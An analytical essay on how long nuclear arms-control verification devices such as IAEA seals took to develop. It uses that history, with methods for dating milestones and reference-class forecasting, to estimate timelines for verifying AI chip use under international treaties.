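# How Long Arms-Control Verification Technology Took to Develop, and What That Implies for AI Hardware

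## AI hardware verification and why past programmes are used to forecast it

AI hardware verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement use their AI chips, the specialised processors that companies buy by the thousand to train and run large AI models, as they promised. No treaty of this kind exists yet, but researchers are already working on the checking devices because rival governments are unlikely to sign one without a way to catch cheating, and because the devices may take a long time to build. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives expert estimates, ranging from two years to never, of how long it will take to develop devices useful between states.

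On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company can credibly slow down alone because less cautious rivals would overtake it, and some suggested a deal similar to nuclear arms control agreements. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already drafted such a deal, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban some research. They made verification a key part of it because the parties would not trust each other.

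### What a state would have to prove

The simplest claim a state might have to show is true is that its chips are where it says they are. Most work on verifying location comes from export control, where US regulators want to know whether smugglers have moved restricted chips abroad. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses the methods for that purpose. Treaty inspectors would need the same information because they can't check chips they don't know about.

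The next thing to verify is what the chips are doing. Training is the long computation that creates a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work. An agreement to pause training could still allow inference. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) uses the term "inference-only verification" for methods that would establish that monitored chips run permitted models and do nothing else. The alternative is to allow some training and check that it stays within a limit, such as a maximum number of arithmetic operations. Lui considers this arguably harder technically, though the parties would give up less of what they want.

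A state might also have to prove which model it is running. Amodo gives the example of a company claiming that the model it uses internally for AI research is a specific one that has passed certain safety tests. It also gives the example of a claim that a training run follows agreed code and data.

All of these claims concern chips that a state has declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, point out that verifiers would also need to rule out undeclared use, both in known data centres (where chips reported as idle may be running) and in secret ones. A device attached to a server can help only with the known data centres.

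The main reason to check chips rather than the models themselves is that nobody can yet determine a model's properties from its internals reliably enough to convince another party. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes this point and then lists the advantages of computing hardware as a target for verification. Frontier AI requires it, and large clusters are physically conspicuous. Chips can be counted and withheld, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. One company, TSMC, manufactures roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the cooperation of relatively few firms.

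*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) notes that computing power is much more dual-use than fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors track. The same servers could train a prohibited model one week and serve a hospital the next. Counting chips is therefore only a start, and most of the difficult engineering goes into finding out what they are computing.

### Three routes

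The quickest way to verify compliance is human inspection with existing tools. Inspectors visit data centres, satellites photograph them, intelligence agencies look for hidden ones, and staff can report violations or answer questions in interviews. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as relatively simple, with precedents. They consider the effectiveness of these methods unclear because it depends heavily on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

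Human inspectors walking down an aisle of servers also can't see whether the machines are training or serving a model, but they can much more easily see that the machines are switched off. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites. On this view, better verification technology would let the data centres turn back on.

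One way to do that is with retrofit devices, verification equipment that engineers add to an existing data centre, outside the AI chips. The main candidate is the network tap, which copies the data passing along a cable. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* finds taps most viable on the links between a data centre and the outside world, where traffic is relatively light and the equipment would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's upfront cost. Taps on the much busier links inside the building would probably need to be phased in.

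A tap only collects evidence. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the system first commits to a record of the traffic, so that nobody can change it later without being detected. Inspectors then pick random samples from the record and evaluate them in a room with no outside connection. As part of that evaluation, fast computers re-execute a piece of the declared work. If the results don't match the record, the declaration was false. The design doesn't need chips that both sides trust, because it keeps the fast hardware separate from much simpler devices that do the security-critical jobs, such as comparing results and controlling what information gets out.

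Power meters identify workloads more indirectly, from the different patterns of current that training and inference draw. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a current-sensing coil onto the supply of a GPU (the usual kind of AI chip) and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model using only examples of permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson disguised training by alternating it with declared inference, continuous monitoring caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

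The result is impressive for a coil around a wire, but the monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is weak evidence for a rate, but if that rate held for every chip, a site monitoring 10,000 GPUs individually would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. Monitoring at that scale would require a much lower false-alarm rate or a good way to pool the readings.

On-chip features are verification functions that designers build into the AI chip. Some already exist for security reasons. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes attestation, which lets a chip produce evidence that it is, for example, a genuine NVIDIA product with the latest security updates. It also describes confidential computing, which creates a sealed-off area inside the chip and lets outsiders verify what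 code is running there.

This route could offer the closest view of what a chip is doing, but it also requires the most from the supply chain. Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical problems and suppliers that one side may not trust, and warn that insecure chips might need replacing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects that sophisticated on-chip solutions would take a few years to develop and spread across enough of the world's computing power.

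Cryptography may supplement any of these. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports work on a type of proof that lets a company commit to a model and then show that each response came from it. Such a proof covers only the responses the company chooses to prove, so an inspector would still need another way to learn whether spare chips nearby were training another model.

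### A device that both sides must trust

Arms-control practitioners call the party being checked the host and the party doing the checking the inspector. AI researchers often call them the prover and the verifier. Each party has its own reasons to distrust a measuring device.

Suppose a treaty bans crates heavier than 100 kg from a warehouse, but the exact weight of each crate is a military secret. An ordinary scale from a hardware shop could check the limit, but the host won't let the inspector use one because the dial would reveal the weight. So engineers cover the dial and wire the scale to two lamps, green for within the limit and red for over. The scale now has an information barrier, which is hardware and software that measures a secret object and shows only an agreed answer.

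The barrier protects the host, but because it hides the dial, the inspector can no longer tell whether the green light is accurate or the host has rigged it to shine no matter what is on the scale. The inspector therefore needs authentication, which is assurance that the device is genuine and its readings are true. The host, meanwhile, doesn't know whether the casing hides a memory chip that stores the exact weight or a radio that transmits it, and so needs certification, which is assurance that the device is safe to admit and leaks no secrets.

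These two needs conflict. The inspector would like to take the scale home after the visit and open it up, but the host can't allow that because the scale might contain the secret. The host would like to examine the scale overnight before the visit, but the inspector can't accept that because the host would have time to tamper with it. One solution is to bring several identical scales and choose at random which to use on the crate and which to take apart. Another is to make every component simple enough for both sides' experts to understand fully.

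Building a device that makes the required measurement is a small part of developing verification equipment. The schedule also has to allow time for the two sides to agree on the design and the source of the parts, and then for each side's specialists to try to defeat the device. Any repair that satisfies one side changes the device, so the other side has to examine it again.

In a data centre, the secrets include the model, the training data and customers' information. The device might be a network tap, and the green lamp might mean "only declared inference ran here". The same two worries apply. A tap that reads traffic is an attractive target for spies, and Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop whose participants spent much of their time on how to keep monitoring equipment from giving attackers new ways in. They preferred a design that doesn't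 rely on either side's chips and analyses the evidence on computers that can send very little information out. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that several countries would need to audit the hardware and software together before anyone could be confident that it had no secret "backdoors".

Some chips already have confidential computing, which is close to an information barrier. Two parties agree on a program that both can review. One privately supplies the model, the other privately supplies a set of tests, and both learn only the final result. The board cautions that this is probably not secure against everything a state could do.

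Kimpson's power monitor also has an authentication problem. Its statistical model has to learn from a reference recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly runs training during that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training while raising no alarm on declared work. The failure occurs even though the coil measures the current correctly, because the inspector trusted a recording that the host controlled.

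### Where the technology stands in late 2026

The hardware exists at the scale of a few racks. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-execution on one rack of NVIDIA H200 servers. It has separate projects on power analysis, tap design and memory wipes (proving that a machine's memory holds nothing undeclared). According to the documentation of *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for the same general approach, Amodo graded only 4 of the 17 needed engineering workstreams as active. This figure is second-hand but consistent with the early stage of the work.

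The startup Lucid Computing is focusing on testing verification equipment by attacking it. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a cluster with live workloads inside a government-funded research institute. The institute runs an independent red team to try to defeat the equipment, and sets the test plan without Lucid reviewing it in advance. According to Amodo, the racks hold H100 servers, and the red team publishes its negative findings too. Lucid also offers researchers free use of a site in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing what they find. That site had one cabinet installed, and Lucid's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* does not guarantee that it will contain any GPUs.

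It is important to have an outside team try to break the equipment, since a demonstration without an adversary shows only that a device works. But these installations are small, and the agreements that Baker and colleagues have in mind would cover the use of thousands of AI chips over multiple months. They judged in 2025 that determined states could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until research had made substantial progress. The newest assessments are similar. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical, mutually acceptable arrangements will need further research and testing. A week later, David (in Somerville) still described the technical tools as not ready to deploy.

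### Why nuclear history

AI verification has too little history for forecasters to extrapolate from. In such cases they usually turn to a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate a new one, and nuclear arms control is the obvious choice. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than 50 years of international monitoring and over a dozen agreements with verification requirements. The two fields also pose similar problems, since inspectors in both have to protect secrets, track dual-use items across a whole country and face well-resourced adversaries.

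In the record that Baker reviews, the strongest widely used verification system for each type of nuclear treaty had no known major failures. But each of these systems followed a weaker one, and some of the weaker ones failed badly. Inspections designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite being inspected. If AI verification also has to go through weaker systems first, the date of the first working device will be a poor guide to when a dependable system will be ready.

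Others draw on the same history for different purposes. Amodo cites Project Vela, a US research programme on detecting nuclear tests, as an example of the ambition that AI verification needs. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, goes to the test-ban talks of early 1963 for warnings. For a forecast, the useful question is narrower: how long did each technology take to get from serious development to dependable use, and what sped it up or held it back? These are the cases that can help answer it:

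- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, and has moved from simple metal caps towards electronic designs.
- The IAEA also relies on unattended monitoring, meaning cameras and other instruments that record in a facility while no inspector is present.
- The International Monitoring System (IMS), a network of some 300 sensor stations for detecting nuclear explosions, grew out of decades of research in seismology.
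- British and American laboratories have studied how an inspector could confirm that a state has dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning how the warhead works.
- The United Kingdom and Norway tried to build a single information barrier that a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them could both trust.
- CORONA, the first American photographic reconnaissance satellite, was a crash programme, in which the government spent money and tolerated failures in order to save time.
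- A few cooperative systems reached the field quickly, among them the equipment for the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet teams measured each other's nuclear tests.

CORONA needed no consent from the Soviet Union, so it is good evidence about how fast engineers can work under pressure but poor evidence about how fast rivals can agree on a device. The British-Norwegian barrier is closer to the reverse. Several of these development times also depend heavily on the starting date chosen. The IMS appears to have taken far longer when counted from the early seismology than from the treaty that created the network.

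## Choosing when development starts and when it counts as finished

A development time is the gap between a start date and an end date, and people writing about the same device can reasonably choose different dates. In medicine, for example, people often say that research takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice, and three studies gave that number. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) found that the three had measured different things. One measured the time from original research to its use in practice, one traced papers on newborn care back through four generations of citations, and one measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. The first study's figure was also a sum of averages from studies of separate stages. One of those stages had a range of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for that range gives a total of 17 to 23 years.

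Defence has a similar problem, with two 2026 analyses giving very different figures for the same class of large American weapon programmes. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, Congress's auditor, reports that the 43 programmes that had delivered a first usable capability took about 11 years on average, and that those still under way with a published date were expected to take over 12. Antón's *Recent Improvements in Acquisition Speed to Initial Operational Capability* (2026) found an average of 5.1 years for programmes begun since January 2010. Both count a programme as finished when some military units have the system and can use and maintain it. But Antón starts counting at a formal milestone that sometimes comes after years of work, while GAO includes some of that work. Antón also leaves out all unfinished programmes.

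If a published comparison gives durations without naming both the starting and the finishing event, nobody can safely compare them with anything else.

### Five dated events

The remedy is to fix the same events for every case before looking up any dates. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, did this for medical research. They collected nearly 200 possible milestones and cut them to 11, preferring those that had a clear date, helped to explain delays, and appeared in generally available records. Records of verification programmes are patchier, since governments classified much of the work, so five events are a more realistic number:

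- Need stated: an official body first says in a dated document that it wants the capability.
- Funded work begun: a team first receives money to develop this particular device or system.
- First working prototype: the team shows that the device can make the required measurement on a realistic object.
- First approved or operational use: for IAEA equipment this means authorization for inspection use, the agency's formal approval of a device for routine use by its inspectors. For an IMS station it means certification, which in that network is formal acceptance of the station. For a satellite it means the first mission that returns useful pictures.
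- Full deployment: the planned number of devices is in place and working. This date needs a stated total, such as the number of stations in a treaty, and some programmes never reach it.

The last two events can be far apart in time. Baker and colleagues list developing well-vetted security features for AI chips and getting those features adopted in leading chips as separate challenges. A laboratory could finish developing the features when their adoption had hardly begun.

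Forecasts for AI hardware also often end at different events. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a lead time of 1–3 years for adding a secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers, and 2–5 years for making new chips with stronger security. Only the second range explicitly includes the time for the new chips to spread through the world's stock, so the lead that retrofit devices have may be smaller than the difference between the two ranges. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes verifying rules on data centres as possible "within a few years" if states make a serious effort. Those years are counted from the start of that effort, and nobody knows when it will start.

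*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) correctly notes that the nuclear non-proliferation regime took decades to build. But a regime includes treaties, an agency and the legal right to inspect, so it's a mistake to treat those decades as the development time of a seal or a camera. The word "regime" is usually a sign of this mistake.

### One device, six development times

Imagine a drum counter, a device that records every barrel leaving a uranium store. Inspectors ask for one in 1980. A laboratory gets funding in 1986 and has a working prototype in 1989. No treaty requires the device, so the laboratory stops work on it. In 1997 states sign a treaty that does require it, and the engineers start work on it again. The inspectorate approves the counter in 2000 and has it running in all 60 stores by 2008.

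| Clock starts | Clock stops | "Development time" |
|---|---|---|
| Need stated (1980) | Full deployment (2008) | 28 years |
| Funded work begun (1986) | Full deployment (2008) | 22 years |
| Need stated (1980) | First approved use (2000) | 20 years |
| Funded work begun (1986) | First approved use (2000) | 14 years |
| Funded work begun (1986) | First working prototype (1989) | 3 years |
| Treaty signed (1997) | First approved use (2000) | 3 years |

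All six figures are correct. A reader could cite the 28 years to argue that AI verification is hopelessly slow, or the 3 years to argue that it's nearly here. The two 3-year figures match by coincidence, since one covers the device's invention and the other covers its re-engineering and approval.

The most useful period for forecasting engineering time usually runs from the start of funded work to the first approved use. It excludes the years when people only talked about the device, but includes the testing that makes inspectors willing to rely on it.

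### Waiting and working

Nobody worked on the drum counter between 1989 and 1997, so even the 14 years include only six years of engineering. The gap shows that governments didn't want the device enough to pay for it, but it is very weak evidence of how hard the device was to make.

Morris and colleagues make a similar distinction in medicine between the effort a task requires and waits that add nothing. Hanney and colleagues put research and policy on separate tracks, which can overlap, and measure the time spent on each track and the time spent moving from one to the next. For verification, this means recording the dates of treaties and funding gaps alongside the dates of the device's development. A single unbroken duration that spans a cancelled negotiation or a decade without a budget probably counts political waiting as engineering time.

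Subtracting the idle years can also mislead. Sometimes there is no treaty partly because there is no trustworthy device, so the wait has a technical cause. Components may also get cheaper and better while a project is idle, which may make the job easier for engineers who restart it than if they had never stopped. It's safest to keep both numbers. The 6 years are the better guide to how quickly engineers could build the device if states wanted it now, while the 14 years show how long development can take when states don't.

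Effort is also distinct from elapsed time. If five people built the first drum counter in three years and ten people spent three more years getting it approved, the device took 45 person-years, but that doesn't mean 45 people could have done it in one year. *Acquisition Cycle Time* (Tate 2016) reviews the evidence from software, where Fred Brooks observed that adding staff to a late project makes it later. Lawrence Putnam found that a project has a natural length, that finishing faster costs more, and that complex projects can be shortened only slightly before they fail. Tate also reports work on space probes in which nearly all the partial and complete failures came from missions that NASA tried to develop faster than their complexity allowed. It is therefore an error to divide person-years or a budget by a bigger team and call the result a schedule. A comparison that gives a duration but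 no actual dates is a sign of this error.

A crisis can still save a lot of time. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discusses why a vaccine might take 17 months instead of the usual 17 years. The 17 months don't cover all of the development, however, because researchers had worked on mRNA vaccines for decades before the pandemic.

### The cases that go missing

Abandoned systems are harder to find than successful ones because they may leave only a line in an old budget, rather than manuals and retired engineers. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the similar projects that planners recall most easily are typically the successful ones, so a fair sample has to deliberately include failures.

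Many programmes can fail. Tate cites a review which found that between 1995 and 2009 only about a quarter of the US Army's development spending went to programmes that delivered something to the field. GAO describes a control system for GPS satellites that had been in development for over 13 years and had cost more than $7 billion when the Air Force's acquisition executive recommended cancelling it. A list of completed systems would leave it out, making the average development time look shorter. A table in which every programme succeeded is a sign of this error.

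Tate distinguishes programmes that governments cancelled because they would have arrived too late from programmes that were technically impossible. The first kind belongs in the statistics on duration. The second belongs in the count of failures, but it doesn't show how long a feasible programme takes. A forecast for AI verification needs both the likely duration and the chance that the device never works.

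Programmes that are still running cause a similar bias. In a small example from *Applying Machine Learning to Life Insurance* (2022), four people survive an average of 5.775 years, but two of their records are incomplete. Dropping those two records gives an average of 5.05 years, and treating the time observed so far as final gives 4.6. Both shortcuts underestimate the duration. It's better to record a programme that is unfinished after 9 years as "at least 9 years" than to drop it.

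This probably partly explains Antón's figure of 5.1 years. The data end in April 2025, so a programme that began in 2018 could enter the sample only if it took about seven years or less. Slower programmes from that year are still running, so the sample leaves them out. Antón warns about the small sample (24 recent programmes) and possible differences in complexity, but the sample would show some speeding up even if nothing had changed. GAO's sample may be biased in the opposite direction, because slow programmes can stay in the current portfolio for longer. A note that a sample excludes unfinished cases is a sign of bias towards short development times, especially when the newest cases all look fast.

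This bias can affect forecasts too. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found it on Metaculus, a forecasting site. People who check forecasts only for events that have already happened mostly see the events that came early. The first AI verification devices to be approved could therefore make today's forecasts look too pessimistic, simply because the later ones won't have been approved yet.

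Inherited technology is harder to correct for. A second-generation device often looks quick to develop because its designers could use other people's sensors and algorithms and learn from their mistakes. In Antón's data, programmes that skipped the development milestone because their technology was already relatively mature took 3.5 years on average. Even the recent group of programmes that started at that milestone took 5.6 years. If a successor seems much faster than its predecessor and its development time is counted from a contract or a treaty, it probably relied heavily on earlier work.

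The choice of starting date can also hide restarts. Tate treats three successive attempts by the US Marine Corps to buy a fast amphibious troop carrier as one effort, which began in 1995 and in 2016 still wasn't expected to deliver before 2025. Counting only the third attempt would make development look far quicker. No starting date is perfect for such a case, so it makes sense to date each attempt separately and say what it took over from the last one.

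### Forecasting from a handful of cases

Reference-class forecasting is the formal method for estimating a new project's outcome from those of past projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives three steps: choose a class of similar past projects, find the spread of their outcomes, and place the new project in that spread. The method is meant to avoid basing the forecast on the project's own plan, since plans tend to be optimistic.

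Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and couldn't think of any of the rest that had taken less than seven years or more than ten to finish. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

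*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* adds a correction for the forecaster's own judgement, by pulling an intuitive guess towards the average of the class. If the guess is g, the average is m, and r is a number from 0 to 1 for how well such guesses have matched outcomes, a simple version is:

forecast = m + r(g − m)

A guess of 3 years, a class average of 11 years and a reliability of 0.25 give a forecast of 9 years. Nobody has a track record of predicting how long AI verification devices take to develop, so the reliability should probably be low. The forecast will then depend mostly on the class average, which makes the choice of class very important.

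The reference class is small. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives 20 to 30 projects as the typical minimum, and the nuclear and satellite histories offer only about seven groups of cases. Suppose we had one duration from each group, and AI verification were a random draw from the same distribution. Its duration would be equally likely to take any of the eight places in a ranking from shortest to longest, so there would be a 25% chance that it was shorter or longer than all seven others. With 25 cases, the chance would be about 8%.

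The real position is worse because the seven groups aren't independent. Two involve the same agency, and two involve British laboratories. AI chips also may not come from the same distribution. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) warns that the method has limits when projects are complex and very different, and Flyvbjerg accepts that it's harder to find a good reference class for unfamiliar technologies.

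Adding Antón's 128 weapon programmes would enlarge the class, but a fighter aircraft, unlike verification technology, doesn't need to be acceptable to the rival country. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) describes this trade-off: a large class contains more information but also more cases that don't resemble the new one, while a small class of very similar cases may provide little information and still be biased. With seven groups, a wide range and a close look at what caused each delay are more useful than an average to one decimal place.

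### The row of dates and costs

Development, purchase and operating costs need to be kept separate, because a device can be cheap to develop and expensive to run for 30 years. GAO's total of more than $2.4 trillion for 104 weapon programmes, for example, doesn't include the full cost of sustaining them. Each figure also needs a price year, the year whose prices it is stated in. GAO converts its costs to fiscal year 2025 dollars, but even so, the largest cost decrease it reports among continuing programmes came from a change in how one programme calculated inflation. A single total with no price year may combine different kinds of cost or prices from different years.

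Each of the case histories ends with a row like this one, which uses invented figures for the drum counter:

| Case | Need stated | Funded work begun | First working prototype | First approved or operational use | Full deployment | Development cost | Purchase cost | Operating cost | Price year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drum counter (invented) | 1980 | 1986 | 1989 | 2000 | 2008 | $12 million | $20 million | $3 million a year | 2025 |

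"Not reached" means the event hadn't happened by the latest available record, and "not found" means it may have happened but no public source gives the date or cost. If a source gives a cost without a price year, the figure appears as published, with a note that inflation makes it hard to compare.

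## IAEA seals: from metal caps to electronic and field-checked devices

The IAEA puts seals on containers and rooms to reveal entry, not to prevent it as a lock would. *Material Sealing and Monitoring* (Hymel, 2014) describes a seal as a device designed to leave clear evidence of entry that nobody can erase. For example, anyone can tear the foil under the lid of a medicine bottle, but they can't hide that they did.

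To seal a container of nuclear material, an IAEA inspector typically loops a wire through its fastening and secures both ends inside the seal. Months or years later, the inspector returns and checks whether anyone has cut or opened the seal or its wire. The inspector also has to check that it's the same seal, because the host could cut off the original, take out the material and fit a copy. A good seal therefore has to show damage and carry a mark that nobody can reproduce.

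The container matters as much as the seal. If the host can cut through the back of a box and weld it shut again without leaving a trace, even a perfect seal on the lid is useless. Richter (2008) reports in *Containment and Surveillance* that inspectors still checked containers for such damage by eye.

### The metal cap

The IAEA was using its best-known seal by autumn 1966. The US tax service already had a suitable seal, so the IAEA didn't have to invent one. Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US later worked out how to add solder to make tampering harder.

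The seal is about the size of a coin and has two metal parts that snap together over a knot in the wire. Nobody can separate the parts without damaging them. Before sending a seal out, IAEA staff scratch and solder its inner surface and photograph the pattern. To check a seal, an inspector has to cut the wire and take the seal to headquarters in Vienna, where staff open it and compare the pattern with the photograph.

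Borrowing a tax inspector's seal saved the IAEA time, but that seal was designed to guard against traders, and an IAEA seal may have to withstand a government with its own laboratories. The Acronym Institute published criticism of the IAEA's long tradition of adopting domestic security equipment with little or no modification, and the metal cap was one of the examples.

The metal cap also costs more to use than its materials suggest. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre that develops and tests seals, told Nuclear Engineering International that the materials cost perhaps a dollar per seal, but that examining the returned seals takes about two staff and is fairly subjective. The IAEA uses about 18,000 a year, so the materials cost roughly $18,000, probably less than either examiner's salary.

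### VACOSS and EOSS

An inspector can check an electronic seal on the spot to find out whether anyone has opened it, and when. The Jülich research centre in Germany was working on one in the 1970s. *The Application of Electronic Sealing Systems for Nuclear Material Monitoring* (Stein and Kennepohl, 1978) described the centre's Variable Coding Seal System, or VACOSS, which used a light-carrying fibre in place of the wire. The later production version sent a pulse of light around the fibre every quarter of a second and recorded an opening if the light didn't get through. The inspector could read the record without removing the seal.

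By 1981 the design had reached its third version, which could store up to ten openings and closings and encrypt its data (Bueker and Arning, *VACOSS 3, A versatile and Tamper-Resistant Electronic Sealing System*, 1981). Six years later, Richter, Stein and colleagues were still developing a mass-produced version (*The Series Production Model of the Variable Coding Seal System*, 1987). In 1988 *The Design and Quality Assurance of the VACOSS Series Production Model* reported that the seal had met military standards and that the team had run an acceptance test on eight units.

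Richter writes that the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, began using VACOSS after 1990. That is at least 12 years after the first description and about nine years after the third version. None of these papers gives staffing levels, so development may have paused for long periods.

The IAEA set out what it wanted from the next electronic seal in 1998. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) lists the requirements, which included:

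- memory for 1,000 time-stamped events, compared with ten in VACOSS
- authentication of all the seal's data, using keys of at least 128 bits
- a battery life of more than two years
- operation between −35 and +75 °C
- the ability to connect many seals and read them automatically.

The German firm Dr. Neumann Consultants developed the successor, the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS). It sends laser light through a fibre with a very narrow core, which makes the fibre harder to bypass. It also checks for light when its own transmitter is off, since such light could mean somebody is feeding in a false signal.

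EOSS also defends against much less obvious attacks, such as freezing. At very low temperatures, certain memory chips keep their contents for a long time without power. An attacker could in theory freeze the seal, short-circuit the battery and extract the secret keys that prove its data are genuine. So EOSS monitors its temperature and erases the keys if it gets too cold.

### From requirement to approval

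A working prototype is still a long way from authorization for inspection use. The process has roughly these steps, though some can overlap or come in a different order:

1. The IAEA writes a user requirement. For help from the United States, it issues a formal request, which a project office at Brookhaven passes to laboratories and companies. Haddal, Blair and Finch, in *International Nuclear Safeguards and Sandia National Laboratories (SNL)*, explain that these then submit proposals.
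2. The chosen team designs the device and builds prototypes.
3. Testers expose it to heat, cold, humidity, vibration, shocks and drops. They check that it neither emits too much electromagnetic interference nor fails because of interference from other equipment. They also irradiate it with neutrons and gamma rays. Richter, Rosenstock and colleagues (2004), in *Assessment of the radiation tolerance of the EOSS seal*, describe these as the minimum tests for new equipment.
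4. Independent experts carry out a vulnerability assessment, in which they look for ways to defeat the device. They examine the hardware, the built-in software and the methods of authentication and encryption.
5. The IAEA checks that its inspectors can use the device easily, and tries it out in the field.
6. If the results are good enough, the IAEA approves the device for routine use.
7. Inspectors and facility staff learn to use it. Sandia's course on electronic seals for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, for example, took two days and covered fitting the seals, verifying them and handling cryptographic keys.

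Richter assumes that designing, testing and approving custom-built equipment takes at least four to five years. EOSS took seven, from the 1998 requirements to approval in 2005. Sandia assessed the seal's vulnerabilities in the late 1990s, so the designers must have started by then.

The IAEA's tester reported that EOSS had passed every level of radiation testing, but Köble, Metzger and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of the IAEA-Euratom nuclear radiation test procedures version 2.0*, found that nobody had properly defined a pass or a fail. They expected no radiation safety problems from the seal's components in the field, but couldn't confirm that the seal would work up to the specified radiation levels. They proposed revising the criteria and repeating all the radiation tests with 5 to 10 devices. The IAEA approved EOSS the following year, and it's unclear whether anyone repeated the tests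 first. AI verification devices would also need clear pass and fail criteria, and testing the first devices will probably expose gaps in those criteria.

Environmental tests can also find faults that appear only with time. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental seal, made at Sandia, that turns black when air gets in. The seal survived a 3-metre drop, but after three or four months at room temperature, seals could darken enough to look as if someone had tampered with them. The team traced the fault to the soft plugs that the wire passes through, which this design can't do without. The IAEA had asked in its guidelines for a seal that could withstand up to three years at temperatures from −50 to +150 °C.

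### When the assessment fails

The vulnerability assessment poses the greatest risk to the schedule if it comes late. For example, if a new seal passes its environmental tests after four years of work and the assessors then find a way to open the case without leaving a mark, the engineers have to design a new case. The new case may respond differently to shocks, heat and radiation, so the testers may have to repeat the environmental tests.

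Brockman, Johnston and colleagues (2010) warn in *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* that a negative result from a vulnerability assessment can cause delays and considerable expense, or mean that the IAEA never deploys the device. They recommend that assessors work with the designers from the earliest possible stage, which the General Physics Institute in Moscow first suggested in 1998. A weakness is much cheaper to fix in a drawing than in a finished product.

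However, Brockman and colleagues list higher costs and a longer time to deployment among the disadvantages of early assessment. In a hypothetical case where it added six months to every project and a late failure delayed a project by three years, early assessment would save time on average only if it prevented a late failure in more than one project in six. A device that has to withstand attack by a state could easily have a failure risk above that level.

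The IAEA tried this approach on an adhesive seal, a sticker that inspectors use for 24 hours or less. Richter reports that a design contractor and a team of assessors had been improving it in turns since 2004, and that the IAEA hoped to field it in mid-2007, a planned schedule of about three years even for a sticker. It is probably the VOID-3, an improved adhesive seal that Brockman and colleagues say was developed in this way. The independent red team in Lucid's testbed for AI verification equipment could also find weaknesses while they are still fairly cheap to fix.

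Improving an approved device can mean repeating much of the process. The IAEA planned several changes to its Cobra seal, which inspectors identify by the random pattern of fibres inside it. The changes, which included sending light both ways through the loop and adding a new reader, were so extensive that the IAEA treated the project as a new development.

### Sealing many containers, and checking seals on the spot

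EOSS suits places where staff open and close a container often. In a store with rows of spent-fuel containers, however, visiting each seal takes a lot of inspectors' time and exposes them to radiation. On 29 November 2007 the IAEA asked for a cheaper seal that it could use in large numbers.

Sandia responded with the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array. Each seal sends a coded light signal through a plastic fibre and reports by radio to a central unit, which stores and forwards the data. The messages are encrypted and authenticated, and a battery lasts up to five years. *The Development and Application of the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array* (2010) cites tight budgets as one reason for wanting low-cost seals of this kind.

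Funded development began in 2009. In September 2016, *International Nuclear Safeguards Human Capital Development at Sandia National Laboratories* (Haddal, 2016) reported that the IAEA had approved the array for routine use and was starting to buy and deploy it. Approval therefore came at most nine years after the request and about seven years after funding began. Haddal's slides date the request to around 2010, which would shorten the timeline by about three years, but the request document is dated 2007. The engineers also had a head start, since the IAEA was already monitoring an earlier radio seal, the T-1, at a US storage site.

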